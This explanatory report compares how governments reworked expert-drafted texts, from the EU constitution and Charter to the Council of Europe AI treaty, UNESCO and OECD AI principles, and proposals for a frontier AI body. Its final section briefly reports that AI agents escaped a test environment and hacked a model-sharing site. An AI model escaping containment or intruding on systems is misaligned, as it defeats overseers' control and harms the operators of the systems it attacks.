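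Governments dropped the word "constitution", along with the flag and the anthem. They changed the foreign minister's title and kept the old names for EU laws. They removed the text of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the principle that EU law overrides national law, though a reference in the treaty would still make the Charter binding. Britain could stay out of cooperation on police and justice. The Dutch obtained a stronger role for national parliaments, which could now help stop a Commission proposal. Governments kept the voting thresholds but postponed them to 2014, the date reportedly offered to Spain and Poland in December 2003.

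Tsebelis (2009) describes the result as the substance of the constitution without its symbols. He argues that the text had become a *focal point*, an option that negotiators settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Sarkozy's proposal supports this, since governments had a much shorter alternative and still returned to the longer text. A simpler explanation is that eighteen countries had already ratified, and the German government hoped to use their number to put pressure on the rest. Either way, the convention's draft influenced the treaty four years after the convention dissolved, and after voters in two founding members rejected it.

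Governments signed the new treaty in Lisbon in December 2007. Only Ireland put it to a referendum, and Irish voters rejected it in June 2008. To win them over, the other governments promised that every country would keep its commissioner, which no small government had obtained in two earlier conferences. Irish voters approved the treaty in October 2009. Governments have still not introduced the smaller Commission they planned at Nice and again in 2004.

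### The Charter, before and after it became binding

Governments made fewer changes to the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2000, when its legal force was still undecided, the leaders accepted the text as it stood. Governments began to negotiate over it only when the second convention proposed to make it binding.

Governments then concentrated on the last four articles, which govern how courts apply the rights. The second convention had already adjusted these articles to reassure governments that the Charter would not give the EU new powers. It had added to the preamble that courts should interpret the Charter "with due regard" to the explanations that the first convention's praesidium had prepared. In 2004 governments repeated this instruction in the articles and extended it to the updated explanations. Britain pressed hardest, fearing that judges would otherwise find rights in the Charter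 that did not exist in British law.

Governments turned the drafting body's own explanatory notes into a limit on what the Charter could mean, which is an odd outcome for such a body. Grevi thought this would restrict the courts and prevent the Charter from developing. Dehousse and colleagues were less worried, arguing that the notes are not law and that judges would have consulted them anyway.

In 2007 Britain and Poland obtained a protocol on the Charter. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that both countries still had to respect the Charter, although many people had taken the protocol for an exemption. The rights in the first fifty articles became binding in December 2009, almost exactly as the first convention had written them.

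## The Council of Europe's AI treaty: from open committee to closed negotiation

Like the EU constitution, the Council of Europe's AI treaty began in a broad preparatory body and ended in bargaining among governments. The European Convention gave EU governments a complete public draft to revise, whereas the Council of Europe's committee handed over a list of elements instead of finished articles. Parliaments had no vote at either stage of the AI treaty, and governments did most of the drafting in a closed group.

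### What CAHAI proposed

The Committee of Ministers, through which the Council of Europe's 46 member governments take decisions, set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, representatives of the member governments sat with observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, with the EU, the OECD and UN bodies, and with people from civil society, universities and companies. Only member governments could take decisions, but everyone else could speak, submit text and join the working groups.

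In December 2020 CAHAI's feasibility study recommended a new binding treaty rather than a non-binding text or changes to existing treaties. A public consultation the next spring drew 260 responses. Most respondents supported a binding treaty, but they disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly. Some, mainly from companies and technical groups, feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation.

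CAHAI published its main report, *Possible Elements of a Legal Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2021. The report recommended a binding treaty covering both public and private actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and give people a right to human review of public-sector decisions made or informed by AI, unless there were overriding reasons against it.

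CAHAI also advised writing the treaty so that states outside Europe could easily join if they shared the Council of Europe's standards. CAIDP, a non-profit that campaigned throughout the talks, interprets this in *The CoE Convention on AI* as putting the standards ahead of global reach. Governments later tended to put global reach first.

The elements were close to what elected members had already asked for. In October 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, had called for a binding treaty that covered companies. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member who followed the treaty talks on the Assembly's behalf, recounts in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Assembly considered companies' voluntary ethical principles inadequate.

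### Who negotiated the treaty

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI in 2022, with a mandate to write the treaty. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired it. The 46 member states could vote, while the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the Vatican, took part without a vote. Another 68 representatives came from civil society, universities and industry, among them staff of Meta, Microsoft and IBM. They could speak in the plenary, but their organisations needed the consent of all member states to be admitted.

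Schneider and the secretariat wrote a "zero draft" for the committee's second meeting, in September 2022. They told delegates it followed most of CAHAI's ideas, according to the minutes in the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023). The draft included people's rights to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to see records of its use and to have a person review important decisions. It also defined practices that might be prohibited, such as some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour.

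The EU could not yet respond officially because its own AI Act was still in negotiation and the European Commission had no mandate for the treaty until November 2022. Hoxtell's interviewees said Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had one. Campaigners objected to the EU's wish to "align" the treaty with the Act. They argued in AlgorithmWatch's *Council of Europe treaty on AI* that the Act sorts AI systems by risk, whereas a Council of Europe treaty should start from people's rights.

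### How the drafting group closed

At the September meeting the United States proposed that only states that might join the treaty should draft it. The International Chamber of Commerce attended as an industry observer, and its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that Canada and Britain spoke in favour. It also says that the committee never formally approved the proposal, but that the minutes presented it as a decision. The official minutes record that the committee decided to set up the drafting group, and they name no country. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said the United States had pressured the secretariat.

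In January 2023, six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the conference that represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, asked the committee to reconsider and give them seats in the drafting group, or at least let them observe. Four member states supported closer observation. According to ICC, Britain and the EU suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed. So even if the September decision was doubtful, the committee had now clearly decided to exclude the organisations. Hoxtell reports that the Commission had at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States.

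Euractiv reported that the Americans wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Officials told Hoxtell that a closed group would work faster and that governments would speak more frankly, since their positions had been leaking.

Schneider also argued, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), that CAHAI had been the open stage and that the negotiations built on what it had learned. He added that observers could comment before and after every drafting session and would receive each new text within days, with reasons for the changes. Critics replied that the committee's own terms of reference called for more than this, as Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argues.

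CAHAI's open stage also gave observers little to hold governments to, because a government can claim that many different wordings honour a list of elements. In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), the excluded groups asked the negotiators to use CAHAI's report as "the baseline for subsequent text".

The comment procedure also worked less well than Schneider had promised. Observers had little time to reply, and they could not easily consult their own members because the drafting group's documents were confidential. Civil society representatives often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. Meanwhile the committee kept admitting observers, including two organisations at the meeting where it set up the closed group and four more in January.

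The rule also excluded elected members. Ævarsdóttir could speak in the plenary and propose wording on behalf of the Assembly, but she could not enter the drafting group. She writes that the group settled some of the most important compromises, especially on the treaty's scope, at the very end. The plenary had no time to debate them meaningfully.

### Whether the treaty covers companies

In September 2022, before the drafting group had met, some delegations suggested concentrating on public authorities. Statewatch read the zero draft as covering only AI that the public sector operates. The official summary fits that reading less well, because it mentions "additional requirements" for the public sector, which suggests that other duties applied more widely.

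The draft that the committee published in December 2023 left open how the treaty would apply to private companies. Option A did not exclude them. Options B and C treated them differently from public bodies, requiring governments only to take appropriate steps or to address the risks gradually. The talks stalled at the January 2024 meeting. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), by the American law firm Akin Gump.

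In the negotiations, the EU wanted the treaty to apply to companies unless a state exempted them (an *opt-out*), while the United States wanted it to apply to companies only if a state chose to include them (an *opt-in*).

The American case rested mainly on domestic law. Congress had not passed a general AI law. President Biden could use executive orders to direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but not to regulate AI companies in general. American officials therefore offered binding rules for governments' own use of AI and for companies working for them. They also thought that broad principles would attract more democracies and help in the rivalry with China.

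SIIA (2024), an American trade association for software and information companies, made a blunter argument in a letter to the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, during the January meeting. It opposed "binding standards for private industry" in the treaty and warned against giving up regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". But the companies that attended the talks were fairly quiet. They wanted broad principles consistent with those of the OECD and the AI Act, as did most governments. Hoxtell found that the companies' attendance fell sharply after the committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023.

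The Commission replied that AI can violate people's rights whoever uses it. Civil society groups went further, arguing that most of the risks come from the way companies design and use AI. In an open letter to Blinken, critics wrote that if a clause conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to "sacrifice safeguards". They had a good point, because domestic law explains why Washington needed an exemption but not why the treaty should make exemption so easy for everyone else. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions for the same reason.

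The EU's bargaining position was weak because Germany, France, Spain and several other members considered broad membership more important than an ambitious text. EU companies would have to follow the AI Act whatever the treaty said, so a looser treaty did little harm within the EU.

Article 3 of the final text applies the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main duties to companies or by "other appropriate measures". The Commission secured the requirement to declare. Parties must later report on what they have done.

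Hoxtell calls this an opt-in and concludes that the treaty exempts most private activity. That is true of the detailed duties, but no party can ignore companies entirely. The explanatory report says that to address a risk, a government must adopt or maintain laws or other measures, not merely acknowledge it. Since "maintain" allows existing measures, a government might need to do very little.

### National security

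The United States wanted stricter treaty rules on national security than the EU did. American officials, with China in mind, argued that any country could eventually join, so governments that abuse rights in the name of security should have to accept limits on security uses of AI or stay out.

EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility under the EU treaties, and they had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the Council of Europe's treaty. The United States eventually accepted that the EU would not change its position.

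National defence was a simpler matter because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (Bertuzzi, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the draft already left defence out and governments were discussing a broader exemption for national security. An option in the December draft would have let a state restrict the treaty only where necessary to protect essential security interests. The adopted text instead frees a state from applying the treaty to activities that protect its national security, with "the understanding" that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

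| Text | Companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| CAHAI's elements, December 2021 | Covered, as public bodies are | Defence outside the organisation's remit |
| Zero draft, September 2022 | Additional duties for the public sector; full scope disputed | Defence excluded |
| Published draft, December 2023 | Three options, from full coverage to gradual steps | One option allows only necessary restrictions for security |
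| Adopted treaty, May 2024 | Covered when acting for public authorities; otherwise each party chooses how | Both exempt, on the understanding that security activities respect international law |

Hoxtell concludes that the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, and the two exemptions fit that conclusion well. The United States secured the exemption for companies, and the EU secured the one for national security. Each was protecting limits that already existed in its own law. The study draws on seven interviews, including only one each with civil society and business representatives, so it is a better guide to the main bargain than to smaller influences on the text.

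An open drafting group probably would not have changed either exemption, because the American and European positions were set at home and observers already knew roughly what they were. But observers in the room could have reported who gave way on smaller points, and they might have had time to improve the wording of the final compromise.

Several smaller provisions also became weaker or disappeared. The final articles omit the right to human review, as well as the whistleblower protection and the separate duty to protect health and the environment that were in earlier drafts. Privacy and non-discrimination became "principles" instead of individual rights, and governments only have to assess whether a dangerous use needs a ban.

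The committee also took the part of the project that was easiest to check out of the treaty. CAHAI had recommended a method, later called HUDERIA, for assessing an AI system's effects on rights and democracy. In January 2023 the committee decided to adopt it separately, as non-binding guidance. According to ICC, industry observers had worried that a compulsory method could conflict with the AI Act. The treaty still requires risk assessments, which Hoxtell counts as a success for civil society, but states can choose how to do them.

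Civil society's other gains were mostly in the text accompanying the rules. Hoxtell credits it with the "understanding" on national security and with passages on environmental assessment in the explanatory report. Such notes can matter, as they did for the EU's Charter, because the European Court of Human Rights may consult them when interpreting the treaty.

### The Assembly's eleven amendments

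The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers sent it to the Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March, asking for an opinion as soon as possible. The Assembly had promised one in April so that ministers could adopt the treaty on time. Its members therefore had about four weeks to examine a text that governments had negotiated for two years.

The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report regrets that the treaty does not cover public and private actors equally, which it calls "a significant loophole". It proposes eleven amendments:

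- replace the blanket security exemption with restrictions that a state can show are necessary;
- delete the separate exclusion of national defence;
- name free and fair elections among the democratic processes to protect;
- add a duty to protect health and the environment;
- mention judicial review of complaints;
- mention human review of decisions;
- include the environment in risk assessments;
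- require states to create mechanisms for banning or limiting uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- protect whistleblowers;
- give national oversight bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints;
- invite national parliaments and the Assembly to help monitor the treaty.

None of these changes appears in the articles that ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. Several would have restored wording from earlier drafts or CAHAI proposals that governments had already considered and dropped. Others, such as the mention of elections, would have required very little of governments. The timetable probably mattered, since any change could have given another government a reason to reopen negotiations.

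Ævarsdóttir considered the treaty's limited scope its worst fault, but she proposed no amendment on companies because she thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen that compromise. Her draft instead "strongly calls on" all member states to apply the main duties to companies in full when they ratify. She also proposed that the future Conference of the Parties, the meeting of states that have joined, check how each state deals with companies.

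States have since taken three approaches to private actors. Norway declared when it signed in September 2024 that it would apply the main duties to them. The EU made a similar declaration in May 2026, but will do so through the AI Act, whose postponed rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 without specifying them. These declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

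### What the looser text bought

By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, counting the EU as one. Fifteen are Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Together, the 15 and the EU's 27 countries make up 42 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

All 21 signatories took part in the negotiations, so the flexible text has not yet attracted any country from outside them, though several, including Brazil and South Korea, had expressed interest in becoming observers. Six of the 11 non-member states that took part have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and the Vatican.

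All five governments that threatened to stay out signed, which is the best evidence that the concession on companies made a difference. Members outside this group may also have liked the flexibility. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. But North Macedonia wants to join the EU and would then have to apply the AI Act, so it might well have signed a stricter treaty.

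Signatories have been slower to ratify. The EU did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No other signatory had followed by late October. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who has rescinded the executive order that shaped the American position. Governments loosened the treaty partly to include the United States, which will probably not be bound by it for years, if ever.

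Member states could have adopted a treaty that covered companies without American agreement, because the United States had no vote. The United States would have stayed out of that treaty, and Britain probably would have too. The other governments decided that a treaty without these countries was worth less to them than one with a weaker clause on companies.

That decision was defensible in March 2024. The United States was home to most of the leading AI developers, and Biden was still president. The Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime had started among like-minded countries and later spread well beyond Europe. A state can also strengthen its declaration on companies at any time without renegotiating the treaty, though it can weaken the declaration just as easily.

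The loss of strictness matters less in the EU than it would in a country that joins the treaty without its own AI law. Under an opt-out, that country's government would have had to extend the treaty's duties to companies or publicly exempt them. Now it can promise "other appropriate measures" and keep its existing laws.

The treaty needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If four more signatories, three of them members, ratified in January 2027, it would take effect that May. Until the treaty takes effect, there is no Conference of the Parties, so the reporting and peer pressure that Ævarsdóttir hoped would gradually bring companies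 under the treaty cannot begin.

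## UNESCO and OECD: expert drafts of AI principles that governments finished

Governments loosened the Council of Europe's treaty while turning it into binding law. They also finished two sets of non-binding AI principles that experts had drafted, one at UNESCO and one at the OECD. If governments rewrite drafts mainly to avoid legal duties, they would have had little reason to change these two. They seem to have changed the OECD draft very little, but at UNESCO they proposed more than 300 amendments, and some of the changes made the text stricter than the experts' draft.

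### How UNESCO's experts wrote their draft

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, where every member state has a vote, asked the organisation's director-general for a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI within two years. The following March she appointed 24 independent experts, balanced by region. They met online because of the pandemic and wrote a first version in about six weeks.

UNESCO consulted the public from June to August 2020. It received more than 800 online responses and held regional meetings and workshops with about a thousand participants. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultation produced more than 50,000 comments on the text. The experts revised it between August and 7 September. That is over 2,000 comments per expert in about a month, so they must have relied heavily on whoever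 sorted and summarised them.

The experts then handed over their draft. By the end of the year 48 member states had sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working these into the text. Governments therefore negotiated a revised draft, which had, for example, eleven policy areas instead of the experts' ten.

### Eight minutes per amendment

Government delegates from 102 states met online in April 2021. The United States, which had left UNESCO, attended as an observer. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that the delegates got through only a small part of the text in five days.

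The chairman, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded countries to discuss only amendments that mattered greatly to the country proposing them, concerned substance, kept the text effective and did not repeat an earlier debate. He moved the rest of the work to informal consultations, where 130 experts from 70 countries considered over 300 amendments in just over 40 hours, or about eight minutes for each. These consultations could not make decisions, and any state could reopen a point at the second formal session in June.

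The chairman enforced his rules, and Iran could not have one amendment discussed because it had missed the deadline. When Russia proposed new wording on impact assessment in June, he refused to open the subject but had the rapporteur note Russia's concern. Russia and Iran made most of the objections that the rapporteur attributes to a named country. They often had little support, and gave way once the report recorded their position. This let a government show people at home that it had disagreed, without blocking the text.

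### The experts' draft beside the final text

Delegates approved the wording of the recommendation in June 2021, as UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) shows. The General Conference adopted the recommendation that November.

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Text that states approved, June 2021 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No ban | AI systems "should not be used" for either | Stricter |
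| Legal personality for AI | AI systems should not have it | Same wording | Unchanged |
| Impact assessment | States should introduce it, with UNESCO's help | Adds testing before release, but UNESCO helps only "interested" states | Mixed |
| Follow-up | Index comparing states' policies; everyone "must" respect the principles | No index; everyone "should" respect the principles; states apply the text "on a voluntary basis" | Looser |

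It is not clear who proposed the ban on *social scoring and mass surveillance*, and the rapporteur does not mention any debate about it. Governments probably added it between April and June. In April, Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that commented throughout the process, criticised the draft in detail (Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021)). It quoted the experts' old wording of the sentence that now comes just before the ban, and did not mention a ban. In August, the group welcomed the ban as additional language.

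UNESCO's recommendation bans the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which is surprising because UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance (Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021)). But the recommendation defines neither term, so a government can support the ban and maintain that its own cameras are ordinary policing. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible, did not name any country when she explained the ban to the press, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch still thought the wording on mass surveillance was better than anything in the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act (AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021)). The Commission may have been more cautious because it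 was drafting rules that police forces would have to obey.

*Legal personality* would allow an AI system to own property or be sued in its own name. The experts opposed it because a person or company should always be responsible for what a system does. Most governments agreed, but Japan thought it was too early to settle the question, and the rapporteur noted its comment.

On *impact assessment*, governments added that developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market. This is the recommendation's closest equivalent to the pre-release testing that frontier AI rules require, but it specifies no method, threshold or outside tester, so a developer could meet it with very little effort. Governments also added that public authorities should prohibit a use of AI if their own assessment finds that it would violate human rights. But they decided that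 authorities need to publish assessments only "where appropriate". They also limited UNESCO's help to interested states, which partly met Russia's wish for help only on request.

The text became clearly weaker on follow-up. An index would have let journalists and campaigners see which governments were doing least. Without it, each government mostly monitors itself. The final text also omits a paragraph asking states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI. Governments kept the experts' sentence calling for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but it leaves others to write those standards.

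Governments thus mostly strengthened rules that nobody would enforce and weakened the arrangements for checking their own compliance. They also weakened some of the rights language. The experts' lists of grounds on which nobody should face discrimination included sexual orientation and gender identity. Delegates could not agree on the lists at the first formal session and settled them in the informal consultations. The agreed version omits both grounds, though it ends with "any other grounds". The experts had also given people a right to know when an algorithm makes a decision about them. The final text says instead that people should be told, and adds that they should be able to ask a member of staff to review and correct the decision.

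### What the voluntary label bought

Several delegations used the recommendation's lack of legal force as an argument against diluting it. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to national legislation. A large majority refused, because a non-binding text could not override any country's laws. Russia also proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis". Other delegations thought the phrase redundant but accepted it, then cited it when they opposed softer language on companies' responsibilities.

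Whistleblower protection is an example of what this made possible. It was added after the experts' draft and stayed in even though Russia and Iran objected that it would mean nothing under their laws. Governments later left both whistleblower protection and human review out of the Council of Europe's treaty, which would have made them legal duties.

The negotiation also pleased some of the experts' critics. The experts had written that ethical principles could give guidance where the law was unclear or missing. Global Partners Digital and several governments feared that states would use this to replace human rights law with something vaguer. The final wording puts human rights law first. Global Partners Digital still complained about undefined terms such as "quality of life" and thought that human oversight should cover many more decisions.

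About half of UNESCO's 193 member states took part in the formal negotiations, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not rejoin UNESCO until 2023. Golpayegani and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing the recommendation as the only international AI document made by consensus among all recognised countries.

### The OECD's short negotiation

The OECD's expert group of 2018 and 2019 had the more modest job of writing a "scoping proposal", according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The group included companies, unions and campaigners, as well as officials from governments that later adopted the principles. The OECD's list of participants also includes officials from Russia and Singapore, which are not OECD members.

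After the experts' last meeting in February 2019, OECD governments took about three months to finish the text, compared with 14 months at UNESCO. The evidence that they changed little is indirect. The OECD's digital policy committee wrote its draft by "drawing on" the experts' final document, which could mean copying it or starting again. The experts' main published paper covers what an AI system is and the stages of its life cycle, both of which are also in the recommendation's definitions. But the short timetable left little time for a dispute, and there are several reasons to think that governments did not want one.

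The OECD text consists of five general principles and five general recommendations to governments, so any government that signs it can claim to comply already. It has no legal force, so no government had to ask whether its parliament would agree. The OECD's 36 members at the time were mostly wealthy democracies with similar ideas about markets and rights, and even the Trump administration, which disliked most international rules, endorsed the principles. Government officials were also present while the experts worked, so they could object before the experts handed over the draft.

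In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles taken from the OECD's. The G20 includes China and Russia, which are not OECD members, as Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*. Governments evidently did not need shared political values to agree on wording this general.

By December 2023, 46 countries had adhered to the recommendation, eight of them from outside the OECD. In a report to its governing council, the OECD (2024) judged the principles "fit for purpose overall" and counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. This is weak evidence that the principles work, because governments reported their own policies and many would have written a strategy anyway.

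The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that it covers systems that generate content. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both drew on the new definition, which is the most precise part of the recommendation. In May 2024 ministers added passages on misinformation, misuse and responsible business conduct. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesirable ways.

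The government committee proposed both revisions. Experts from companies, universities and civil society still advise the OECD through a network, but no new expert group drafted the changes. The outside experts who helped draft the original text have had less say in its revisions.

### Red lines at the European Commission

A text can be softened before its drafters hand it over, as happened in the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members, many of them from industry, in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group.

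Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, had to work out "red lines" with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando. These were uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Metzinger's examples were lethal autonomous weapons, governments that score their citizens, and systems that people can no longer understand or control.

In April 2019 Metzinger described what happened next in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The chairman politely asked whether the words "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive message, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. By his account, three of the red lines disappeared and the others were weakened to "critical concerns". He blamed the group's composition, which he said included only four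 ethicists, and accused industry of *ethics washing*, which means organising ethics debates to delay laws.

Metzinger himself conceded that the guidelines were the best text of their kind in the world. Voluntary advice to developers was also the wrong place for a ban. Two months later the same group published recommendations to lawmakers that included a ban on scoring people on a mass scale. The AI Act now prohibits social scoring, the only one of Metzinger's three examples that the EU has banned. The Act does not cover military systems, and although it requires human oversight of high-risk AI, it does not forbid systems that nobody fully understands.

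The evidence for this answer is stronger on the outcome than on the process. Metzinger is one member describing private meetings, but the published text does contain the phrase "critical concerns", as he reported. A ban on scoring by governments would also have little effect on the companies in the group, so its return does not show that they would have accepted red lines on their own products. No government negotiated over the guidelines afterwards, and the Commission published the group's final text unchanged.

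### Legal force, precision and membership

The table sets these three texts beside the European ones.

| Text | Legal force | Precision | Who had to accept it | Changes after the hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Charter, 2000 | Undecided | Medium | 15 governments | None |
| EU constitution, 2004 | Binding once ratified | High | 25 governments | Limited, mostly to protect vetoes |
| OECD principles, 2019 | None | Low | 36 governments | Probably few |
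| Expert group's guidelines, 2019 | None | Low | European Commission | None |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | None | Low, but about 100 recommendations | 193 governments | Many, in both directions |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Binding once ratified | Medium | 46 governments, with outside states at the table | Many, mostly looser |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary, but tied to a law | High | Commission and member states, yes or no | None |

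Whether a text is legally binding seems to predict whether governments make it stricter or weaker better than it predicts how much they change it. Governments amended the non-binding UNESCO recommendation heavily, but often made it stricter. The EU Charter is the best test, because governments accepted the text unchanged while its legal status was undecided and started to add limits when it was about to become binding.

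Precision matters less than one might expect, mainly because the most precise text, the EU code, went to governments that could not amend it. The UNESCO case suggests that governments care about a particular kind of precision, since they accepted a flat ban with undefined terms but removed an index that would have measured governments themselves.

Membership may explain the contrast between the OECD and UNESCO, since UNESCO's larger and more varied membership included the two governments that objected most. But Russia also belongs to the G20, which adopted principles drawn from the OECD's text within weeks. A varied membership probably causes trouble only when a text contains something specific enough to object to.

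Who sits on the drafting body may matter as much as any of these. Few or no changes followed the hand-over when those who could later resist a text were among its drafters, as governments were at the OECD and companies were in the Commission's group. UNESCO's experts sat as individuals, and governments made their changes afterwards, where others could see them. Drafters can also soften a text in advance without anyone in the room asking them to.

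Seven cases are too few to separate these influences. The OECD principles had no legal force and were worded generally, the OECD's members were like-minded, and officials were among the drafters. Any one of these could explain why the principles passed so easily. The cases are also not independent, since five are European, many of the same governments took part in several of them, and the later texts borrow from the earlier ones. The OECD entry is the least certain. If the OECD's committee heavily rewrote the experts' proposal in those few weeks of 2019, the contrast with UNESCO would largely disappear.

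## Designs proposed for a frontier AI drafting body

No international body is responsible for drafting frontier AI standards. Calls for one multiplied in September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Political leaders, academics, campaigners and AI companies have proposed designs. Most specify who should write the text but give much less detail on who could change it afterwards or what would apply if talks failed.

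### The leaders' statement

Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

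The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Finnish foreign ministry said nearly 30 countries supported it by early October, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The leaders did not decide who would draft the standards. Finnish president Alexander Stubb, who launched the statement with Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. He wants to keep other options open so that governments don't refuse just because of the UN link. Støre hopes the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused than the UN, will take up the subject. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea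 inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* relays both views from Politico's reporting.

At the IAEA, staff draft safety standards with experts whom governments nominate, and a board of 35 governments approves the most important standards. Countries can mostly choose whether to follow them. A frontier AI body that copied this arrangement would give governments control of every stage and reserve no seats for legislators or campaigners. If governments could not agree to create the body, national laws and AI companies' own safety frameworks would continue to apply.

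France has since started its own initiative. On 9 November, President Macron gathered governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, around a text on independent evaluation and incident reporting. The companies promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but the announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

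In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026), suggest a quicker route, in which the UN would compile a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD and UNESCO principles, the Seoul commitments and the technical standards that engineers use. Governments could probably agree on this fast, because many have already accepted much of it. But the baseline would include principles that are too vague for a regulator to use as a test.

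### Citizens chosen by lot

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, chosen at random to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has wanted one for AI since 2023, when she argued for a global version with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (Landemore 2023). Patel and Wilson (2025) report in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a global assembly in early 2025, though its first subject was climate change.

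Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compares the AI race to a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for the hare.

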